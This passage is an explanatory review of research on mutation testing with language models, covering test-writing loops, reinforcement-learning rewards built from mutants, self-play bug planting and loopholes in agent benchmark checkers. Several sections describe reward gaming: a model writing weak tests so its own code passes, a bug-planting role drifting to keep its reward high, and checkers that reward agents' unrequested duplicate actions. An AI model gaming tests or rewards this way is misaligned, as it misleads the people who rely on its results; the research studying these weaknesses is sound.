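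AdverTest found more real bugs than the other test generators in its evaluation. But most of the loop's benefit remained when operator mutants replaced the model's mutants.

### How AdverTest works

1. The test writer receives a Java method and an outline of its class, and writes an initial set of tests. If a test does not compile or run, AdverTest tries six fixed repairs, then sends the error message back to the model.
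2. The mutant writer receives the same code and plants faults, each in a single line. AdverTest asks for 50 mutants or two per line, whichever is more.
3. AdverTest runs the tests on every mutant that compiles.
4. For each survivor, the test writer receives the original line and the changed line, and writes a test to tell them apart. To save on model use, AdverTest waits until the next round to check whether the test works.
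5. The mutant writer plants new faults in lines that no test executes and in lines where a mutant survived.
6. The process returns to step 3. After the initial tests and mutants, the standard version gives the test writer three turns and the mutant writer two, so the test writer goes last.

The model that writes mutants works from the surviving mutants and coverage results. It isn't told to write mutants that pass particular tests, unlike the model in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, which uses a single prompt.

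Suppose the test writer starts with tests of the leap-year function for 2024, 2023 and 1900. The mutant writer produces two faults. One makes the function always return "not a leap year", and the test for 2024 kills it. The other drops the 400 rule and survives. The test writer then receives the line with and without `or y % 400 == 0` and adds a test for 2000.

The tests already execute the function's only line, so there is no unexecuted code to change. But a mutant survived on that line, so AdverTest asks for different faults there. One of them might be:

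`y % 4 == 0 and (y < 1582 or y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)`

This is the calendar mutant written as a single line. It survives all four tests, and the test writer can kill it by adding a test for 1500.

### Results on real bugs

The researchers compared AdverTest with other test generators on 200 bugs from Defects4J and 47 from GrowingBugs, a newer collection. The strongest of the other generators that use a language model was HITS, which divides a complex method into parts and has a model write tests for each. EvoSuite, which uses no language model, evolves a set of tests to execute more of the code.

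| Bugs detected | Defects4J, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Defects4J, GPT-OSS-120B | GrowingBugs, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdverTest | 66.6% | 57.1% | 31 of 47 |
| HITS | 61.4% | 33.9% | 29 of 47 |
| EvoSuite (no model) | 44.4% | 44.4% | 19 of 47 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, AdverTest is about 5 percentage points ahead of HITS and 22 ahead of EvoSuite. The paper's headline figures of 8.56% and 50.20% express these leads as relative increases. AdverTest cost 27 cents per method, compared with 41 for HITS. EvoSuite executed more lines than AdverTest (69% compared with 62%) but detected far fewer bugs.

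AdverTest's lead over HITS is statistically significant when the results from both models are combined. In 95 cases only AdverTest detected the bug, and in 57 only HITS did. But most of this difference came from GPT-OSS-120B, since the 5-percentage-point gap with DeepSeek amounts to only about ten bugs.

Every tool wrote its tests for the fixed version of the program, and the researchers then ran them on the buggy version. The results therefore show how well the tests would catch the bug if it came back, but not whether a developer with only the buggy code would have found it.

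The fix can also suggest the right fault. In one method from a charting library, the bug appeared when a block was wider than its container. The fixed code calls `Math.max`. AdverTest's mutant writer removed that call in one mutant and changed it to `Math.min` in another, which recreated the bug. Both mutants survived the initial tests, so the test writer tried a container narrower than the block. No other tool detected this bug, but a fixed rule that replaces a call with one of its arguments might have produced a similar mutant, so the example does not show that a language model was needed to write it.

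### Operator mutants in the same loop

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of AdverTest and ran each version on 50 of the Defects4J bugs, using GPT-OSS-120B:

| Version | Bugs detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdverTest | 27 | 88% |
| Major's operator mutants instead of the model's | 23 | 86% |
| Test writer knows that mutants survived, but not which ones | 20 | 78% |
| Test writer receives unexecuted lines instead of mutants | 17 | 80% |
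| Initial tests only | 13 | 69% |

The loop detected 14 more bugs than the initial tests when it used the model's mutants, and 10 more when it used Major's. About 70% of the gain therefore did not depend on a language model writing the faults.

The remaining difference of four bugs could easily be chance. Even if the full version detected all 23 bugs that the Major version did, plus four others, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of the model's mutants, which is plausible, especially because Major's fixed rules cannot produce a new kind of mutant for a line where one has survived. But the two versions may also have differed in the number of mutants.

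In another experiment, the detection rate rose from 35.3% with the initial tests to 67.6% after nine turns. The starting rate differs from the 26% for initial tests in the table, although the paper describes the same bugs and model. This experiment may have used a smaller set, because the two rates match 12 and 23 bugs out of 34 but don't match any whole number of bugs out of 50.

The researchers then rebuilt AdverTest for Python and tried it on 12 bugs reported after GPT-OSS-120B's training data ended. It detected seven. The model had concentrated its mutants in some places and written none for many important lines that the tests executed. When AdverTest also prompted the model for mutants on those lines, it detected 11.

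A rule-based tool is less likely to leave such gaps because it applies its operators wherever they fit. The researchers did not try operator mutants on the Python bugs, so the improvement from seven to 11 may be due more to where the mutants were placed than to the use of a language model to write them.

### A critic loop that uses only operator mutants

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) studies a loop in which the faults come from mutmut, a rule-based Python tool, rather than from a model. One model, the tester, writes an initial test suite. A second model, the critic, receives the mutants that survive this suite and writes tests to kill them. Otterson chose mutmut so that the faults would not depend on any of the models under test.

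The loop stops after four rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row kill no new mutants. A new test counts only if it passes twice on the original code. Otterson pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

The tester was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the critic was either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In the first experiment, each version of the loop generated its own initial tests, whose quality varied by chance. Five initial suites for one module later killed from 29 to 45 of its 69 mutants. In the second experiment, both critics therefore received identical copies of each saved initial suite, with five suites for each of four Python modules.

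| Module | Survivors killed by the Claude critic | GPT critic's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 50% | 44 |
| idna | 99% | 1 |
| packaging | 77% | 20 |
| rag-guard | 87% | 7 |
| Average | 78% | 18 |

The 78% average has an uncertainty range of 59% to 94%. Some surviving mutants may be equivalent to the original code, which would make the true success rate higher. Meta's ACH had a much lower success rate, but it used an older model on large Android classes.

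The 78% measures how well the critic kills mutants it has been shown. Otterson did not run the new tests on real bugs or other faults, so they may be less useful against those. The experiment also did not include a critic that wrote extra tests without seeing the survivors. AdverTest made that comparison, and hiding the survivors reduced the bugs detected from 27 to 20.

The Claude critic cost $11.14 for 457 kills, or about 2.4 cents per kill, compared with $2.01 for 523 kills, or about 0.4 cents per kill, for the GPT critic. Their prices per token were similar, but the Claude critic wrote nearly seven times as much text and had ten replies rejected, while the GPT critic had three rejected.

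### Measurement errors in the critic study

An early analysis of the first experiment had made the GPT critic look far better than the Claude critic. In that analysis, the GPT critic killed every mutant that the Claude critic killed, plus 217 more (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶).

Almost all of this difference came from an error in the experiment's software. The software cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens, rejected the incomplete tests and recorded no kills. It set no such limit for GPT. The automatic checks missed the problem, but a review of the finished analysis caught it. Otterson then raised the limit, added a check for incomplete replies and repeated the affected runs. One module dropped out because the repeat runs kept failing. In the remaining four, the difference fell to five mutants, with a p-value of 0.0625.

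A later review of the draft paper pointed out that the critics had started from different test suites, which led to the second experiment.

The GPT critic's 18-point lead in that experiment also depends heavily on one run. On the packaging module, a formatting error and a reply that exceeded the new 32,000-token limit left the Claude critic with no kills, while the GPT critic killed 39 of 40 survivors. Without that run, the average lead falls to 13 points. A developer using the same software would face such failures too, but they are weak evidence of which model is better at thinking of tests.

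### Cases missing from both the faults and the tests

AdverTest uses the same model for both roles. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of input, it may write neither tests that use that input nor faults that depend on it. For example, a model that overlooks years before 1582 would write neither the calendar mutant nor a test for the year 1500. The tests could then kill every mutant and still have a gap that the loop doesn't reveal.

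A model that overlooks a fault when writing tests may still think of it when writing mutants. In AdverTest's Defects4J experiment, the same model wrote both the mutants and the tests, and 36% of the mutants that compiled survived.

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write test suites for 165 command-line programs from specifications alone. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the mutants, but its own test suites killed only 38% of them. However, each mutant was based on a test in an existing reference suite, so Sol did not have to find the case itself when writing the mutant.

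These surviving mutants show that a model can write faults that its own tests miss. They cannot show how many cases the model overlooks both when writing faults and when writing tests, because no mutant covers those cases. Finding them requires faults from another source.

### Using different models

An obvious remedy is to have one model write the faults and another write the tests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, examined how often different models make the same mistakes. They collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models and simulated majority votes among the programs. Groups of five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, while groups that mixed models achieved 44%.

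Their measure of shared failures also rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. This would be a particular concern for a mutation loop, which is supposed to find neglected cases. But part of the increase comes from the measure's maximum, which rises with the number of tests, from 3 with the ten ordinary tests per problem to about 4.4 with the 20 or so edge-case tests.

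In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with 48 agent-written versions of a missile-defence program. Over a million random inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Majority votes among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which could mislead any model.

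*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that several models produced the same security faults, such as unsafe redirects to other websites, and that some became more common over successive rounds of model review.

The evidence from tests is mixed on whether different models have different blind spots. Otterson's graph-guard results suggest that the Claude critic has one that the GPT critic lacks. The Claude critic killed exactly five of the ten surviving mutants in each of five runs, including three in which none of its replies were rejected. The GPT critic killed all ten in four runs and seven in the other. But when Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites of three models, the share of mutants killed rose only to 59%, from 54% for the best single model.

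A fresh conversation with the same model may also help. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and write tests for them. A second instance, without access to the first one's conversation or tests, then wrote its own tests from the specification. It added more after reading the code and some surviving mutants.

Of 46 planted faults, the builder's tests caught 85% on average and the second instance's caught 95%. Two faults that the builder's tests always missed made the program tie a repeated request or a place in a list to a login session instead of a user. The builder had written this behaviour correctly but never tested it. The second instance's tests caught these faults in six of ten attempts.

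When GPT-5.5 took the second role, it caught only 85% of the faults. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task, so this result does not show that using a different provider is unhelpful. The second Claude instance also had more chances to write tests than the builder, so the fresh conversation may not explain all of its advantage.

None of these experiments changed the model that writes the mutants while keeping the test writer the same. To compare mutant writers directly, researchers could run AdverTest's loop with each pairing of two models, and with an operator tool writing the mutants, then score the resulting tests on bugs from another source.

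### Checking by running the code

Both loops run the tests to check whether a mutant survives, so the result doesn't depend on a model's own assessment of its test. But running the tests doesn't add cases that are missing from both the mutants and the tests. The tests in Otterson's loop must also pass on the original code, so, like Meta's hardening tests, they can require the code to keep an existing bug.

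Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) show how a mistake can pass from the code to the tests in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs written by five models, then asked the same models to write tests for them. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25% when it started a new conversation with only the task description.

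The tests written from the description detected more faults because they were more likely to contain the right expected answer, even though in many cases they reached the faulty behaviour less often. A model that has seen the code may choose an input that exposes the fault but give the program's wrong answer as the expected one, so the test passes despite the fault.

### Holding out real bugs

Bugs from outside the loop offer a more independent check, especially if people wrote them. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests based mainly on model-generated data missed human-written bugs much more often than model-written ones. Human errors were more varied than the models' errors, which were similar to one another. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) also found that programs written by people often fail on different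 inputs from those written by models.

The Defects4J bugs partly serve this purpose for AdverTest. With DeepSeek-V3.2, its final tests missed about a third of them. Some of these misses may be blind spots in the model, but others are failures of the loop. There were 57 bugs that only HITS detected, and it used the same model as AdverTest. The model could therefore write tests that detect these bugs, but AdverTest's mutants and prompts had not led it to do so.

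Defects4J is not a completely independent check, because the models may have seen its bugs during training and AdverTest worked from the fixed code. The models are less likely to have seen the newer Python bugs, but there are only 12 of them, and AdverTest worked from the fixed code there too. Developers can use a missed bug to improve the loop, but they then need new bugs to test whether it has improved.

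## Mutant-writing models inside reinforcement learning

Unlike AdverTest's loop, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the tests. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. When the task is to write a test, the program can use mutants to score each attempt.

In the most direct comparison, a coding agent solved 43.0% of new issues after training with both model-written and operator mutants, and 40.4% after training with operator mutants alone. Its tests also became better at separating correct patches from wrong ones. But the comparison does not show whether the agent's tests caught faults that a suite with a perfect score on operator mutants would miss.

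### How a test earns a reward

A simple scoring rule rewards a test that passes on a correct program and fails on a wrong one. Without both conditions, a model could score well by writing a test that always passes or always fails.

The wrong programs used in training determine what the model learns. Suppose the training set has only two wrong versions of the leap-year function, one that always answers "leap year" and one that always answers "not a leap year". Tests for 2023 and 2024 kill both and earn the full reward. Adding tests for 1900 or 2000 would not raise the reward, so training does not reinforce testing such cases.

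Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) call this limit a "fixed-difficulty ceiling" in *ATGen*. They trained a model to write tests for wrong solutions to programming problems. Once the model could expose a wrong solution, their software looked for a harder one that passed the model's latest test but failed a set of human-written tests.

Before training, 14% of a 7-billion-parameter model's tests were correct and exposed a fault. Training with a fixed set of wrong programs raised this share to 34%, and training with the harder programs raised it to 37%. Most of the improvement therefore came from reinforcement learning itself, and the changing set of faults added about three percentage points.

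The harder programs were GPT-4o-mini's failed attempts at correct solutions. Li and colleagues chose not to ask for deliberate bugs because a model might then learn to detect artificial flaws instead of realistic ones. The same concern applies to training on mutants.

### A reward based on mutants of a patch

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix bugs and test its own fixes. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,061 records of earlier repair attempts. They then used reinforcement learning on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 270 for evaluation.

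Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent makes six attempts at an issue. Each attempt produces a patch and a test for it.
2. The software makes eight mutants of each patch. Some come from mutation operators and others from Claude Opus 4.8, which does not change during training.
3. The software runs the benchmark's official tests, which the agent cannot see, and discards any mutant that passes. The remaining mutants, along with any of the agent's other patches for the issue that fail the official tests, form the set of known wrong programs.
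4. The software runs the agent's test on this set. A wrong program counts as killed only if an assertion fails, meaning that a result differs from the one the test expects. A crash does not count.
5. If any mutants survive, the agent sees them and can revise its patch or test, for up to three rounds.

Claude writes its mutants from the patch and is not asked to make them pass a particular test, unlike the models in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*.

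The reward for an attempt is:

*R* = 3.0 × *C* + 1.0 × *V* + 0.4 × *E* + 0.2 × *P*

*C* is 1 if the patch passes the official tests and 0 otherwise. *E* depends on where the agent made its edit, and *P* on whether it reproduced the bug first. *V* scores the test:

*V* = *k*/*n* + 0.5 × *A* + *h*

Here the test kills *k* of the *n* known wrong programs, and *A* is 1 if it kills them all. The last term, *h*, is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. With these weights, a correct patch always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however good the tests are.

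Suppose the agent has correctly repaired the leap-year function, and the known wrong programs are three mutants. One always returns "not a leap year", one lacks the 400 rule, and one is the calendar mutant. A test with assertions for 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000 kills the first two, so *V* is 0.67. Adding an assertion for 1500 also kills the calendar mutant and raises *V* to 1.5.

The training method also gives extra credit to individual assertions. Each killed mutant earns a fixed amount of credit, split equally among the assertions that kill it. If that amount is one unit, the assertion for 2000 receives 1.5 units, the one for 1500 receives 1, and the one for 2024 receives 0.5. The assertions for 2023 and 1900 receive none, because none of these mutants gets those years wrong.

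Step 3 limits what the agent can learn. If the official tests had no century year before 1582, the calendar mutant would pass them, the software would discard it, and the assertion for 1500 would earn nothing. The agent gets no reward for catching a mutant that the official tests miss, and SWE-ABS found many gaps in SWE-bench's tests.

### Eight mutants in five fault classes

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the reward with an example that combines two real runs, one on Matplotlib and one on Django. In the example, a rule rejected a character that it should have allowed as a separator. The agent reproduced the failure and then made a small change to the rule.

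The eight mutants come from the Matplotlib patch, which changed 11 lines in one file. They include two boundary faults, two wrong values, two control-flow faults, one logic fault and one fault in the code's effects. A test that checked only that the reported input no longer caused an error would have killed at most one of them, for a *k*/*n* of at most 0.125. The agent's test checked exact outputs for inputs chosen to expose each class of fault. It killed all eight mutants through failed assertions, so *V* was 1.5.

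The published record lists the line and fault class of each mutant but omits its code and the assertion that killed it. The example therefore shows how the scoring works, but readers can't tell from it whether mutation operators could have produced the same mutants.

### What each part of the reward contributed

The researchers then retrained the agent with one part of the method removed or changed at a time. The first column of figures is the share of held-out issues the agent solved at its first attempt, according to the official tests. The second is precision, the share of correct patches among those the agent's tests accept.

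| Version | Issues solved | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| No reward for varied attempts | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| *E* and *P* count even when the patch and test are both poor | 41.1% | 37.9% |
| No extra credit for individual assertions | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| No revision rounds | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| Assertion credit assigned at random | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Crashes count as kills | 39.6% | 33.0% |
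| Less weight on correct patches | 38.9% | 43.2% |
| No mutants | 38.1% | 29.5% |

Removing the mutants had the largest effect on both measures. Without them, the agent did slightly worse than one rewarded only for correct patches, which solved 39.6% of the issues. Counting crashes as kills also reduced precision considerably, presumably because a test can crash on a wrong program without checking its results.

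After reinforcement learning, the tests rejected 87% of the wrong patches in a fixed collection, up from 73%, and accepted 80% of the correct ones, up from 72%. Acceptance of correct patches rose even though the penalty for rejecting one is small compared with the reward for killing every mutant, which could have made the tests too strict. Precision, the share of accepted patches that are correct, remained low partly because correct patches seem to make up only about a tenth of the collection.

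Tests that are too strict are still a problem. Another version also took credit away from assertions that rejected correct alternative patches. The tests then accepted 84% of these patches, up from 78%, and the agent solved slightly more issues.

### Changing who writes the mutants

The next table compares sources of mutants. All three versions that used a language model also used mutation operators. The last column gives the share of held-out issues for which the agent's test killed every scored mutant.

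| Source of mutants | Issues solved | Precision | Every mutant killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system (Claude Opus 4.8 and operators) | 43.0% | 41.7% | 15.6% |
| Model from the agent's own family, and operators | 41.9% | 39.8% | 13.9% |
| Weaker model, the same size as the agent, and operators | 41.1% | 37.5% | 11.8% |
| Operators only | 40.4% | 35.0% | 9.5% |

Every version with a language model did better than operators alone, and the strongest model did best on all three measures. Compared with training without mutants, operators alone gave a little under half of the full system's gain in both issues solved and precision.

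The difference in precision, 41.7% compared with 35.0%, is the better evidence that model-written mutants improved the tests, because the researchers measured it on patches that other systems had written. The difference in issues solved is only seven out of 270. The table gives no margin of error, and a difference that small could easily be chance unless the two versions solved almost the same issues. The study also had no version with model-written mutants alone, so it cannot show whether the operators were still needed.

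A second comparison comes closer to measuring gaps in the tests. It gives the share of training issues for which the tests killed every mutant from the source used in training, and the share of new mutants that the tests killed on held-out issues.

| Source of mutants | Training issues with no survivors | New mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88% | 85% |
| Model from the agent's own family | 95% | 78% |
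| Weaker model | 99% | 71% |
| Operators only | 100% | 66% |

Operator mutants were the easiest to kill during training, but the resulting tests did worst on new mutants. A perfect score on operator mutants was therefore a poor predictor of how well the agent would test new code.

However, the 100% and the 66% come from different issues, so the 66% reflects unfamiliar code as well as new mutants. If the new mutants came from Claude, the full system also had the advantage of having trained on similar ones. A direct check would be to take tests that kill every operator mutant of a patch and run them on Claude's mutants of the same patch.

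Mohsin and colleagues also calculate how confident one can be in a test that has no surviving mutants. If it kills *M* randomly chosen mutants, then with 95% confidence at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*M*) of all mutants from the same source would survive it. This limit is 8.9% for 32 mutants and 4.6% for the 64 used in the operators-only version. That version has the better guarantee because it used more mutants, even though its tests killed the smallest share of new ones. The calculation does not apply to faults from another source.

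### From mutants to real mistakes

The researchers also tested the full system on wrong patches from sources increasingly unlike its training mutants. The table shows the share of these patches that the agent's tests rejected.

| Source of wrong patches | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators used in training | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| Other operators | 64% | 73% | 84% |
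| A language model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% |
| Real mistakes by other systems | 51% | 62% | 74% |

The paper attributes the decline from 91% to 74% to the growing distance from the training mutants. But the original model was not trained on mutants, and its rate fell further, from 72% to 51%, so real mistakes seem to be harder to catch regardless of training.

Reinforcement learning improved the rate by 11 or 12 percentage points for every source, so the benefit carries over to real mistakes. There is no such breakdown for the version trained only on operator mutants, so it is unclear whether this carryover depends on a language model writing the faults. The 74% is also hard to reconcile with the earlier 87%, since the collection behind the 87% is supposed to contain real mistakes too.

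The gains extended to two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, reinforcement learning raised the share of issues solved from 15.7% to 20.2%.

### MIST-RL's reward for new kills

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, a test earns credit for every mutant it kills. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write tests one after another and rewarded each test only for killing mutants that earlier tests had missed. A test that kills no new mutants incurs a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer.

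MIST-RL generates all its mutants by fixed rules, using six types of operator that change arithmetic, comparisons, logical connectives, assignments, constants and signs in Python code. On HumanEval+, the trained model's tests killed 74% of the mutants with an average of 6.1 tests per exercise, compared with 46% and 7.6 tests for CodeRM-8B, the model it started from. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded repeated kills as well as new ones, the trained model's tests killed 65%.

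In one exercise, a function checks whether a list can be sorted by moving items from the end to the front. A mutant starts its loop at 2 instead of 1, so it misses lists that need exactly one move. CodeRM-8B's tests used longer lists that needed either no moves or at least two. MIST-RL's tests included `[2, 1]`, which needs one move and so kills the mutant.

The improvement was much smaller on a more practical task, choosing the best of several solutions to each of the 164 HumanEval exercises. With ten candidates per exercise, MIST-RL's tests led to a correct choice for 80 exercises, compared with 75 for CodeRM-8B's. With 20 candidates, the figures were 103 and 101. So killing many more operator mutants helped only a little in rejecting real wrong solutions.

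Such a reward can penalise a useful test. Once the four leap-year tests have killed every killable operator mutant, a reward based on those operators would penalise a further test for the year 1500 as redundant. If the set included the calendar mutant, the same test would earn a reward. Zhu and colleagues did not try adding model-written mutants to see how often this matters.

### Self-play SWE-RL: one model plants bugs and repairs them

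In the methods described so far, the model in training writes tests or patches, and the mutants come from elsewhere. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Meta, trained a single model to plant bugs and repair them. The system starts with a real project and its dependencies, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

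In its first role, the model finds out how to run the project's tests, plants a bug and removes or weakens some of the tests so that they no longer reveal it. Automatic checks then confirm that:

- the chosen tests pass on the original code;
- enough of them fail once the bug is in place;
- some of the failing tests pass after the model has weakened them;
- every changed file contributes to the bug. The software restores one file at a time and requires at least one failing test to pass again, a check that the paper calls inverse mutation testing.

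In its second role, the model receives the buggy project and a description of what the tests checked before they were weakened. Its repair counts as correct only if it passes the original tests. Some failed repairs become the starting point for new, more complicated tasks.

These bugs survive only because the model has weakened the tests. The system rejects any bug that the project's original tests cannot catch. The method therefore creates training tasks but does not look for gaps in developers' tests.

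The model earns +1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failed one. For a planted bug, the reward depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

| Planted bug | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the automatic checks | −1 |
| No attempt succeeds, or all do | −0.8 |
| Some attempts succeed | 1 − 1.8 × *s* |

The formula favours bugs that are difficult but not impossible to repair. The reward for a bug is 0.775 if one of eight repair attempts succeeds and −0.575 if seven do.

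Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Code-A1* that a model may learn to write easy tests if it also writes the code and can see that code while writing the tests. It loses some reward for the weak tests but gains it back when its code passes. They avoid this by training two models with opposing rewards. Self-play SWE-RL uses one model but judges repairs with the project's original tests, so weakening a test does not help a repair pass.

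### The collapse into one-line bugs

When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`. A mutation operator could make the same change. These bugs gave the model little to learn from when it tried to repair them.

More specific instructions prevented this. One prompt told the model to remove large pieces of code, or whole files, but keep the project runnable. To repair the damage, the model had to work out what the missing code did. Another prompt told it to study the project's history and undo selected past changes, which produced more realistic and varied bugs. Training improved the model with all the prompts, but a random mixture of these two gave the best results.

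A simpler reward, given for any bug that passed the automatic checks, did almost as well as the reward for difficulty. Wei and colleagues suspect that the success rate of a few repair attempts is too noisy to teach the model what makes a bug useful. In this system, the instructions seem to have done more to produce good bugs than the contest between the two roles did.

The full method raised the share of issues solved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It also did better than a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with bug reports and tests that people wrote or selected. But the study did not include training on bugs from mutation operators.

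Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, had less success with their own smaller version of the method. It raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 29.1%, a difference of about one standard deviation between evaluation runs. In a separate analysis of 63 sets of four repair attempts, all four failed in 47 sets and all four succeeded in three. In this kind of training, the model learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it could learn nothing from those 50 sets. Adding successful repairs from a stronger model, and using them to select tasks, raised the score to 31.7%.

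A more capable bug-planting model might not solve the problem. Wei and colleagues argue that it could keep its reward high by making one narrow kind of task harder and harder, while the repairing model learned nothing useful. They recommend basing the bugs on a wide range of real code and limiting how far the bug-planting role can drift from its original instructions.

### Unrequested changes in AppWorld and WorkArena

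Reinforcement learning also depends on checkers for tasks other than programming. AppWorld tests AI agents on simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena tests them on office software in a web browser. Researchers also use both benchmarks for training.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, applied mutation testing to these checkers. The correct sequence of actions for a task took the place of the program, and the checker took the place of the test suite. Abrich made small edits to the correct sequence by hand. Some edits left out part of the task or entered a wrong value, while others completed the task but also changed something nobody had asked for. A separate check of the stored data determined whether each result was wrong.

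| Edit | AppWorld: runs | Rejected | Wrongly accepted | WorkArena: runs | Rejected | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing work or a wrong value | 168 | 168 | 0 | 93 | 84 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | 48 | 9 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The remaining runs passed without a confirmed fault. In 33 AppWorld runs, the extra action did not increase the database's count of changes. Nine WorkArena runs correspond to equivalent mutants because the edit left out a value that the form already contained by default.

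In one of the AppWorld tasks, an agent has to request money from colleagues who have not paid their share of a dinner. The checker accepted a run that sent one of them the same request twice, because it confirmed that the required changes were present but did not count them. Adding a count to the checkers for the affected tasks made them reject all six faulty runs and still accept the six correct ones.

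WorkArena checks for changes to other parts of a form, but it could lose the evidence before it graded the run. Checking after every step caught only some of the unrequested changes. A version that kept the evidence until the end rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

Three published training methods use AppWorld's tests to calculate rewards, and all three would give the run with the duplicate request the same reward as a correct one. Training would neither favour nor discourage duplicates. In AppWorld's published records, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request repeated the same call, although all 29 failed the task. Abrich did not train a model to see whether such mistakes would become more common.

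The counts do not show how often either checker fails in practice. Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code and acknowledges that the contrast between the two kinds of edit partly reflects where Abrich looked. A separate audit by Sun, which Abrich cites, had a similar result. Of 110 harmful changes to the final data in three benchmarks, the checkers missed ten, all of them unrequested.

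Finding the AppWorld faults did not require a language model. The edit that exposed them repeated the last action that changed any data, a rule that a program could apply to any task. The important step was deciding to test for unrequested changes. With only omissions and wrong values, both checkers would have had perfect mutation scores, and more mutants of those two kinds might never have revealed the faults.
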